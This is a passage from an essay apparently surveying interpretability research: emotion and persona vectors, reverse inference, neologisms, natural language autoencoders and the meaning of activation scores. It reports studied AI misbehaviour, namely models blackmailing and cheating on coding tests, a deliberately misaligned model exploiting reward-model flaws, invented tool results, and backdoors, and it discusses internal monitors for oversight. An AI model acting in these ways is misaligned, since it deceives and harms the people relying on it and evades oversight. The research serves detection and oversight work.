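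6. Anything in a state with these causes and effects is desperate.

The study provides good evidence for the first two claims. The claim about ordinary runs is plausible because, even without steering, the vector spiked at the points where the steering results suggest it would matter. Ablating the vector in runs where it is naturally active would show whether doing so makes blackmail and cheating less common.

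Even a well-tested vector does not allow someone to infer the state from the activity alone. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), describes how it usually goes: earlier studies found a brain area active when people engaged in some mental process, a new study finds the same area active, and the researchers conclude that their participants were engaged in that process. The argument is valid only if nothing else activates the area. Otherwise the activity is evidence whose strength depends on a ratio:

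$$\frac{P(\text{process} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{no process} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{no process})} \times \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})}$$

Poldrack estimated the last term for a region around Broca's area, which is known for its role in language. In a database of imaging experiments, the region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%), a ratio of about 2.3. Seeing the region active should therefore raise someone's confidence that a task involves language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only 20%. A smaller region at the same location had a ratio of 4.5, so a more specific unit gives stronger evidence. The psychology paper *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that some researchers have overreacted to Poldrack by treating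 every reverse inference as invalid.

The ratio matters for Anthropic's proposal to monitor vectors such as "desperate" for early signs of misbehaviour. Since the vector is also active when the model reads about other people's desperation, it might often be active in a service that advises people on debt, even if the assistant never misbehaves. Researchers can identify cheating without looking at the vector, so they can measure how much more often it is active before cheating than at other times. They cannot yet do this for desperation because they have no independent way to tell when a model is desperate.

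### Whose desperation the vector represents

The vector might represent the assistant's own desperation, but it might instead represent desperation anywhere in the text, the desperation of whichever character the model is currently writing about, or a tendency towards drastic action with no emotion involved. The table lists three passages that would help to separate these readings, with the activity expected under each reading while the model processes the passage.

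| Passage | Emotion anywhere in the text | Current character's emotion | Tendency to drastic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relaxed nurse replies to a desperate patient | high | low | low |
| A desperate prisoner can only sit and wait | high | high | low |
| A relaxed blackmailer, in no hurry, writes to a victim | low | low | high |

Anthropic's results mostly support the view that the emotion vectors represent the current character's emotions. Anthropic calls the vectors "local" because they encode the emotion most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end. The vectors also come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict mostly human-written text. They would have been useful then for predicting what an angry customer or a guilty character does next, before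 there was an assistant whose emotions they could represent. Later training changed how active they are, for example by making "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

If the same vector can represent the officer's desperation and the assistant's, a spike does not show whose desperation it is. Anthropic interprets the spike during the blackmail decision as the assistant's, and the model's reasoning about a deadline supports this. But the model was also considering how to exploit the officer, who was desperate to hide an affair. Researchers could run four versions of the scenario, varying whether the assistant is threatened with replacement and whether the officer sounds desperate or composed. If the spike depends on the threat and hardly changes with the officer's tone, it probably represents the assistant's desperation.

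Blackmail and cheating fit both "desperate" and a general tendency to drastic action, so distinguishing the two requires different tasks. A desperate person might also accept a terrible bargain, ask strangers for help, or keep trying something hopeless. If steering with the vector made the model do these things too, "desperate" would be a better label than "breaks rules under pressure". If steering increased only blackmail and cheating, "breaks rules under pressure" would be better.

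*Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used input texts with no emotion words and guided the model to express different emotions in response. Differences in the activations should then come from the emotion the model expresses rather than from the text it reads. This helps rule out the possibility that a vector only registers emotion in the input. It does not show whether the vector affects only how the model writes or also what it decides to do. Anthropic's example of composed cheating is useful because it addresses that question.

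Even if these experiments all point to the assistant's own desperation, the assistant is still a character that developers train the model to play. In the blackmail scenario, that character plays another one called Alex. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. An audience can correctly say that Hamlet is grieving without saying anything about the actor. Although a blackmail victim receives the email either way, the distinction between character and model matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the model has a lasting wish to survive.

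The vectors are also local. People who are desperate about losing their job usually remain so while they answer routine emails, but the vector fell to normal levels during the routine emails. This does not prove that nothing persisted, because the model can still read the earlier emails and reconstruct the situation when it matters. But the vector does not seem to be a running record of the model's state.

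The final claim, that anything with the right causes and effects is desperate, is philosophical, and steering experiments cannot establish it. Someone who defines emotions by their causes and effects could accept it, although they might ask for a closer match to human desperation than two kinds of misconduct. However well the vector predicts behaviour, the claim will be rejected by anyone who thinks desperation has to feel like something.

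### "Evil", "sycophancy" and "deception"

The same questions arise for persona vectors, which a 2025 paper of that name introduced for monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. To extract one, researchers start from a written definition of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a study of persona control, lists the definitions it used. Its definition of "humorous" mostly describes behaviour, a tendency to use playful or witty language. Its definition of "evil" also includes motives, such as harming and manipulating people "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain. It defines "hallucination" as making up facts to appear more knowledgeable, although many people use the word for any false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever its cause.

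Researchers can observe whether a reply is cruel but not whether there is malice behind it, so a vector labelled "evil" because it separates cruel replies from kind ones might represent malice, villains as a type of character, a menacing style, or advice that would hurt someone. It would help to test the vector on a harmless speech by a cartoon villain, which has the style without the harm, and on a polite, friendly answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If the vector is active on the speech but not on the friendly answer, "villain's voice" would be a better label, and anyone who used the vector to detect harmful advice would miss the more dangerous text. *Steering at the Source* uses a name that doesn't imply motives, "style modulation heads", for parts of the network in its subtitle.

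Steering results can be just as ambiguous. According to the full title of *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), off-the-shelf persona vectors rival targeted steering for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If several vectors can control sycophancy about equally well, successful steering is not enough to label one of them "the sycophancy vector". Sycophancy may also be too broad a concept for one label. *Steering at the Source* defines it by both praise and agreement, but a model could agree with a user's mistake without any flattery. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cites a study, *Sycophancy is not one thing*, that reports separating sycophantic behaviours causally. A single vector for the whole trait might then be an average of several directions.

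"Deception" is harder still, because in its ordinary sense it requires an intention to make someone believe something false. It usually also requires the deceiver to believe otherwise, which raises the separate problem of what counts as a model's belief. A vector derived from lies and honest answers might represent deceit, but it might also represent false statements, the topic of fraud, or a character who is lying. An honest mistake contains a false statement without deceit, and a detective's accurate report on a fraud covers the topic without trying to mislead. A salesman who truthfully says that a car has had "only one owner", but omits that the owner was a racing driver, misleads the customer without making a false statement. A vector that is active on the mistake but inactive on the salesman's statement should be labeled "false statement" instead.

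Finally, the researcher would need to compare cases where a character in a novel lies with cases where an assistant misleads its own user. A vector active in both could still help a monitor if the monitor could also detect whether the model was writing fiction.

### Mental words or functional descriptions

Anthropic accepts that people who attribute human emotions to AI systems may trust them too much or become too attached to them, but argues that avoiding psychological words altogether also has drawbacks. When its researchers describe the model as acting "desperate", they mean a specific pattern of activity with measurable effects, and the word helps people predict those effects. Because most readers know roughly what desperate people do, they can guess that the pattern will appear in situations that no list of dangerous behaviours included, such as a shrinking token budget. Comparing the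 model with a person also provides a baseline for noticing where the two differ.

Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from a Stanford neuroscience group, extends the vocabulary to psychiatric terms, suggesting that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. The group considers it debatable whether people can learn about emotional computations in biological brains from those in a model.

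The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's experience is a warning about such words. He studied how the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, helps animals detect and respond to danger, and he called this a "fear system". *Understanding Emotions* reports that he later considered the name a mistake, because people understand "fear" as the conscious feeling of being frightened. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, he recalls that the "amygdala fear centre" spread to novels, songs, T-shirts and essential oils. People often introduced him as the discoverer of how feelings of fear arise from the amygdala, though he had tried to distinguish the feeling from the behaviour. He also discusses the problem in *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014). According to *The ecology of human fear*, he proposed studying "threat-induced defensive reactions" instead, which researchers can compare across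 species without assuming that a rat feels what a person feels. The narrower term also avoids the mistake of inferring fear from amygdala activity. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate the amygdala too.

A similar description of Anthropic's vector might be "active when the current character faces an urgent threat and has few options; increases cheating and blackmail". Researchers can test each part of this description separately, and it includes no claim about feelings. But it is much longer than "desperate", and people who use it every day will want something shorter. It also still depends on human categories, because someone has to decide what counts as a threat to a language model. The obvious answer, anything that interferes with the model's goals, relies on "goal", one of the words McDermott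 complained about.

Researchers could partly test which vocabulary leads to better predictions by giving different groups of people the word "desperate", the longer description, or only the name G0034 with a few examples. Each group would then predict the vector's activity and the effects of steering in new situations. The "desperate" group would probably predict well in the token budget case. It might do badly at predicting the tone of the steered model's reasoning, because people would expect pleading or panic, but the model would sometimes calmly plan to cheat.

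Most of Anthropic's practical proposals would work equally well with the longer description. Anthropic suggests training models not to associate failing software tests with desperation, which could reduce cheating whether or not a model can feel desperate. It also warns that training a model to suppress emotional language might leave the vectors in place and teach the model to conceal them. That concern requires only that a vector can influence decisions without affecting the tone of the text, as happened in some of the coding tasks. However, when Anthropic describes the aim of this work as "healthier psychology", readers may conclude that the model has a mind that can be healthy or ill.

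## Interpretation without a short human label

McDermott's label G0034 avoids a misleading word, but someone who learns that G0034 spiked during a coding task still has to find out what that means. Instead of using a ready-made phrase, researchers have tried letting people work from the examples alone, coining a new word, and having a language model write several paragraphs about a single activation vector.

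### Spotting the odd one out

A latent may score low on the usual tests because its label is poor, even if the latent itself is interpretable. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) assess latents without using labels. They question the assumption that a latent is interpretable only if a short phrase can express its meaning. They define a latent as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that do not.

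Their main method, intruder detection, is an odd-one-out puzzle with five snippets of 32 tokens each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Four snippets activate the latent, and the fifth activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. If the highlighted words are "2000 kg", "60 mg", "40 tons", "10 days" and "walking", most people will pick "walking", whether or not they think of the phrase "units of measurement".

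The researchers provided the human baseline themselves by solving puzzles for 105 latents from autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the four examples came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. People with less practice reading such snippets might do worse.

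Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved puzzles for the same latents, and its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, the correlation was only 0.52. Two human raters agreed about as well as Claude and people did (0.87), although this was measured on only 40 latents with three to five puzzles each. People mostly found the latents more interpretable than Claude did, so there is little sign that Claude was using patterns too convoluted for people to see.

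The second method, example embedding scoring, needs only a small embedding model, which gives similar snippets similar vectors. For a new activating snippet $q^+$, it compares the average cosine similarity to $N$ activating snippets, $E^+$, with the average similarity to $N$ non-activating ones, $E^-$:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^+, e)\right)$$

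If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2, which correctly places the snippet with the activating ones. The researchers do the same for a non-activating snippet with the two sets swapped, and the final score measures how well these differences separate the two kinds of snippet. The scores' correlation with human accuracy on the puzzles was 0.42 before the researchers fine-tuned the embedding model and 0.78 after. They fine-tuned it on latents that already scored well on detection and fuzzing. Short labels describe these latents well, so they are not the ones that most need a method without labels.

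Fuzzing also had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy, so writing a label first did little harm for ranking these latents. Detection had a lower correlation, 0.48. The best evidence for interpreting latents without labels would be a group of latents for which people reliably find the intruder but every label fails. The correlations are compatible with such latents existing, but don't show how common they are.

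Intruder detection also shares a weakness with tests of labels. A rough idea of the topic is often enough to spot the intruder, because the intruder usually comes from unrelated text.

A variant of the puzzle shows that how strongly a latent activates can matter, which short labels tend to hide. All five snippets activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength. If a latent represented a single yes-or-no feature, this difference shouldn't help, and accuracy should be close to the 20% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a snippet from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time. It found a strong snippet among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong snippet looked like the most typical example. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not both binary and monosemantic.

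### Why researchers might need new words

People who can recognise a pattern still need a way to refer to it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose neologisms, new words for concepts that people want to teach machines or learn from them. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even apparently shared ones, such as sentiment, differ on close inspection. Understanding and controlling a model is therefore largely a communication problem, because people have to refer to its concepts and convey their own.

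Hewitt and colleagues think that a vocabulary for AI should have words more general than a description of single neurons and more informative than a record of inputs and outputs. Words that stay in use in a language tend to have a similar middle level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" is uninformative because it applies to everything. New words can also be combined with old ones, as "house" and "boat" are in "houseboat".

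They also expect neologisms to reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI once found a neuron in a language model that correlated with the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, would remind readers that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. This is a milder version of G0034 and has a corresponding drawback, since readers in a hurry will skip the subscript.

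The paper assumes the premise more than it proves it, and the best support it offers comes from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that some general concept lay behind the move, but nobody has identified one. A study of the chess program AlphaZero by Lisa Schut and others provides stronger evidence. Schut's team looked for teachable concepts that were new to people, whereas earlier researchers had looked inside chess engines for human concepts such as king safety. The team then taught the new concepts to four grandmasters through chess positions instead of definitions. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the teaching succeeded with all four.

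So people can learn a concept without a name for it, even one that is foreign to the best human players. But the study was a favourable case, because all four grandmasters had won a world championship title, in classical, blitz or women's chess, and the researchers wanted learners who were already close to grasping AlphaZero's strategies. Chess also provides clear feedback, since a learner can compare her move with AlphaZero's. Someone learning an unnamed concept from a language model could check her guesses against a unit's activations, but she might score nearly as well by learning a simple cue that accompanies the concept.

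One objection is that people can describe new things by combining words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that the description could be too long to use repeatedly, as if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. Their claim is therefore weaker than their title, since it implies that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than inadequate. They also reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts, because people do not yet know how to do what a superhuman system does. This argument is convincing for chess but more speculative for language models, which learn mostly from text written by people.

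### How a model learns a new word

To teach a model a neologism, the researchers add a token $w$ to its vocabulary and train only the vector that represents this token, $E_w$. Every other number in the model stays fixed. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the new word, a preferred response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that does not. Training looks for the vector that makes the preferred responses more likely:

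$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

A prompt without the new word produces exactly the same output probabilities as before, which is a practical advantage over fine-tuning the whole model.

In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". With the ordinary word, Google's Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions. With the new one, it often did. The second experiment was about diversity. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a series of different answers to each question, and the new word came to mean something like "give another answer, unlike the last". The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would find the right number within $n$ tries with probability

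$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n$$

which is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

Both of these words convey human concepts to a machine. To go in the opposite direction, the researchers had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested with "extremely" and this word, compared with 3.2 when the request also contained "not". The word's outputs revealed something about Gemma's standards, since the negated version led to a refusal and Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings. But the researchers chose the topic, response quality, before they started, and none of the three experiments began with an unexplained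 unit and found a word for it.

### Models that describe their own new words

A new word is little help to people until they know what it means, so in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to explain the words it had learned. They taught Gemma 3 4B one new word for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery or one-sentence answers. For each word, they asked the model for synonyms and then asked it twelve open questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers to the open questions into a description of the word.

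The model could easily invent a description, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. They call this plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each version of the prompt closed. It also gives the existing word whose vector training started from.

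| Concept | Starting word | First synonym | New word | Long description | First synonym in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | accurate | exact | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | single | small | 103% | 127% | 13% |

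Across all seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, the long descriptions 83% and the first synonyms 25%. Several of the synonyms look close in meaning to the starting word. "Exact" is close to "accurate", and "solitary" is close to "single" but unrelated to using the word "like". The synonyms may therefore reflect both what remained of the original vector and what training added. Training the same concept from several unrelated starting words would help separate the two.

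In plug-in evaluation, as in steering tests, the same measured effect does not guarantee the same concept. The description for wrong answers, for example, was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and to reply with a random word or string of characters. It produced even higher scores for wrongness than the training examples had. But someone who read the description would expect gibberish, which is wrong in a very different way from a fluent answer containing a false fact.

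Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word. An English speaker would not guess this meaning from a dictionary, so even an ordinary word in a model's description of itself may not have its usual meaning.

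The researchers also trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a concept with no familiar name. When they used the word to request such answers, 67% of Gemma's replies met the criterion, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. People can thus ask for a quality that they would struggle to recognise themselves. Hewitt and colleagues had noted in their first paper, however, that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

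### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead describe an activation in many ordinary words. They use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from this text alone. It consists of the original model's layers up to the one the vector came from, followed by a linear map.

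With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the text and AR for the reconstructor, training tries to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since it has the text and the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through the choice of words. It writes several explanations of the same vector and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, and training makes these explanations more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its initial way of writing.

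Starting from plain copies did not work because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each, then trained both halves on these lists. The explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4 after this training and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning, so the text still left out between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance.

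Some explanations led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The main advantage of free text over a probe for a chosen concept is that it can reveal something no one would have known to ask about, such as Russian in this case.

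The team also edited explanations to test their effects. Claude had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Another prompt rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. The edit left "odd" and "even" unchanged, so it did more than make the model more likely to output a word from the edit. But the behaviour was brittle, and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

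### Errors in the explanations

Many of the verbalizer's statements are false. Its output for a passage on Korean history included the name of a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The frequency of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

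These checks cover only claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked this way, although they are the reason for using the method. The researchers checked one such claim indirectly, by measuring how often explanations mentioned that Claude was being tested. These mentions became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and stayed level or became rarer when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. In ordinary coding sessions, explanations for 2 of 50 transcripts mentioned a test, and both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations can therefore reflect evaluation as a topic, just as Anthropic's "desperate" vector responds to desperation in other people's emails.

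In another experiment, AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the same documents. When an activation only hinted at the motive, the verbalizer may have added details from those documents. This need not matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the motive. Someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents could give the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model without the hidden motive and check whether its descriptions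 still mention the flaws.

### Whether the text describes the activation

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a true description. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "ship" wherever "cat" was correct, and "cat" for "ship". If $\pi$ is the operation that swaps the two words, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, the result is

$$\text{AR}(\pi(\pi(z))) = \text{AR}(z)$$

The error is the same as with the correct words. Training rewards only the final result, as with the network that added digits correctly while misreading them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

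This has also happened in practice. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments on Qwen2.5-7B that altered the Claude-written guesses used to prepare the two halves. The autoencoders were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements and to the prevailing sentiment of the guesses. But when the guesses were entirely implausible, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, and 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning did little to correct them. So if normal explanations are mostly sensible, that is largely because Claude's initial guesses were sensible, and any systematic mistake in those guesses could also survive training.

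Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information can depend on exact wording or order. The swap of cats and ships might still pass this test, because a reconstructor that reads "ship" as a cat could easily read "vessel" or "navire" the same way. A second reconstructor, trained without the verbalizer, would be more likely to expose the swap. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses such a replacement, and calls wording that works only for the original pair a "co-adapted private code". The replacement has to be independent, because one that learned from the same guesses by Claude would share their mistakes. The rhyme experiment is separate evidence that the words keep their ordinary meanings, since changing "rabbit" to "mouse"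 could hardly have produced a mouse if those meanings were arbitrary.

A verbalizer could also use the activation only to work out what the input was, and then rely on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two earlier methods do this. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training, and LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text instead of activations.

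| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading activations gave no overall advantage, so success on these questions does not show that a verbalizer has revealed anything about the model beyond the model's input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text was about as accurate as LIT on most of the tasks, so LIT could plausibly succeed by recovering the input too. In a further test, the verbalizer contained factual knowledge that the model under study lacked, and its answers often came from that knowledge.

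Natural language autoencoders are less prone to some of these problems. Their explanations are shorter than the contexts, so they cannot copy the whole input, though they sometimes quote sentences from it. The verbalizer also starts with the same knowledge as the model it describes, so it is less likely to report facts that the model lacks. But this makes it harder to tell whether a fact came from the activation or from the verbalizer. Anthropic's five main evaluations do not resolve this, because a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of them, as the researchers acknowledge.

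A better test uses information that the model has but the text does not reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests models that have learned to keep a word secret, and a judge gets three guesses at the word after reading the explanation. In another test, the researchers break a tool that the model needs for a clerical task and keep the cases where the model invents a result without admitting it. A judge looks for phrases such as "mock license records" in the explanation of an activation from the invented passage. Results on the second test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of the autoencoder. The secret-word test is informative only if the verbalizer has not learned the word in its own training.

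Activation oracles, which include models trained like LIT, answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Specific questions can make invention more likely because each one provides a cue for a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer into an oracle, rewording the questions shifted its scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. An oracle can also avoid mistakes by being vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed the training to address both invention and vagueness. They report that the oracles became substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable.

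For now, the explanations are most useful as a source of hypotheses, which is how Anthropic used them in the language-switching case. They also take too much compute to run everywhere. Each activation's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens.

### Whether oversight needs words

A sceptic may doubt that a concept without words can help people oversee AI. A safety team has to decide whether to stop a model, explain the decision to others and perhaps write a rule for future cases. "G0034 was active" is a poor basis for any of these, because nobody can say whether G0034 is a concern or predict where else it will appear. Intruder detection does not help much, because someone can recognise that four texts belong together without knowing whether what they share is dangerous.

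The objection is strongest when people must give reasons, and much weaker when they only need to detect something. Suppose an unnamed unit is active in 60% of coding sessions in which a model cheats and in 2% of the others. A team could use the unit to choose sessions for review without naming it. The reviewers would still need ordinary words to describe the cheating they find when they read the code.

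A team that relied only on readable explanations could also miss information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations cannot be put into words. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which the model might be unable to describe even though other techniques can detect it.

An unnamed unit is still harder to trust in new conditions. If the model starts to cheat in a different way, a team that understands the unit has some basis for guessing whether it will still respond, while a team with only the percentages has to collect new cases and measure again. A short label often gives false assurance here, as the labels did for the latents that missed Cyrillic Serbian. The grandmasters' experience suggests that people can become familiar with some unnamed concepts by studying enough good examples. A safety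 team could try the same with a unit it depends on. Its members would predict the unit's activity on new transcripts until they were reliably right, and only then look for a word.

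## Activations, scores, logits and calibrated probabilities

Suppose again that an unnamed unit is active in 60% of the coding sessions in which a model cheats and in 2% of the others. The probability that the model cheated in a session where the unit is active also depends on how often the model cheats. It is 23% if the model cheats in 1% of sessions and 88% if it cheats in 20%, so neither activation rate is that probability. Reverse inference from brain activity depends on base rates in the same way.

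Many numbers in interpretability work look like probabilities, but nobody has compared them with the observed frequency of an event. "Score" is a safe word for any number used to rank cases or compare with a threshold. Before calling a score the probability of an event, a researcher has to name the event and check that its frequency matches the scores.

### What each number measures

| Number | Range | What it gives without further testing |
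|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | any number; never negative after ReLU | the strength of the unit's response, on its own scale |
| Activation rescaled to 0–10 | 0 to 10 | the activation relative to a chosen maximum |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | how closely two vectors point the same way |
| Logit | any number | a score before the sigmoid or softmax |
| Sigmoid output | 0 to 1 | the same score on a bounded scale |
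| Softmax output | 0 to 1 | one option's share among the options listed |
| Next-token probability | 0 to 1 | how often the model writes that token when it samples at temperature 1 |
| Probability stated in text | usually 0 to 100% | what the model wrote |

The scale of a raw activation is partly arbitrary. In an autoencoder with ReLU, multiplying a latent's encoder row and offset by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten makes every activation of that latent ten times as large but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the length of the decoder directions sets the scale, but an activation of 8 is then a distance in activation space, not a degree of certainty.

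The 0–10 scale comes from the prompts for simulation scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a prompt in which 0 means that the latent would not activate at all and 10 means that it would activate very strongly. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) requires non-negative whole numbers. If researchers rescale activations to this range using the largest activation in their sample, an activation of 8 becomes 2 when the largest is 40. If the sample lacks the text that produced the 40 and the largest activation is instead 16, the same activation of 8 becomes 5.

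Simulation scores are usually correlations, so they don't depend on the scale of the predictions. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for activations of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also replaces real activations with simulated ones inside the network, which requires two extra parameters to match the size of the real activations.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses the cosine similarity between a label and a text to rank texts by how likely they are to activate the latent. These similarities are not probabilities, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance. Ranking depends only on their order, so it does not matter whether they run from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.9.

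Classifiers usually compute logits first. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid turns a logit $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. For $K$ options, the softmax does the same for each option $k$:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \qquad \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z})_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A logit of 2 gives a sigmoid output of 0.88. The sigmoid turns any number, even the temperature outside, into a value between 0 and 1, so the range alone doesn't show that an output is a calibrated probability. Softmax outputs add up to 1 because the formula divides by the total. If a classifier's only classes are cat and car, its outputs for those two classes will add up to 1 even when the picture shows a flamingo.

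A next-token probability is a softmax output over the model's vocabulary. It is the probability that the model samples this token at temperature 1, and it can also be a good estimate of how often similar text continues that way. It is not the probability that the resulting sentence is true. If many people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that predicts text well should give "Sydney" a substantial probability.

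### Why a strong activation is not a high probability

Suppose the "plural nouns" latent activates at 8 on "dogs" and 4 on "cars". Both words are certainly plural nouns, so the larger activation cannot mean that the label is twice as likely to apply to "dogs". The size of an activation may reflect how typical the example is, how much of a property is present, or interference from other features. In the earlier colour example, the red latent activated at only 0.5 on a yellow that contained red at full strength.

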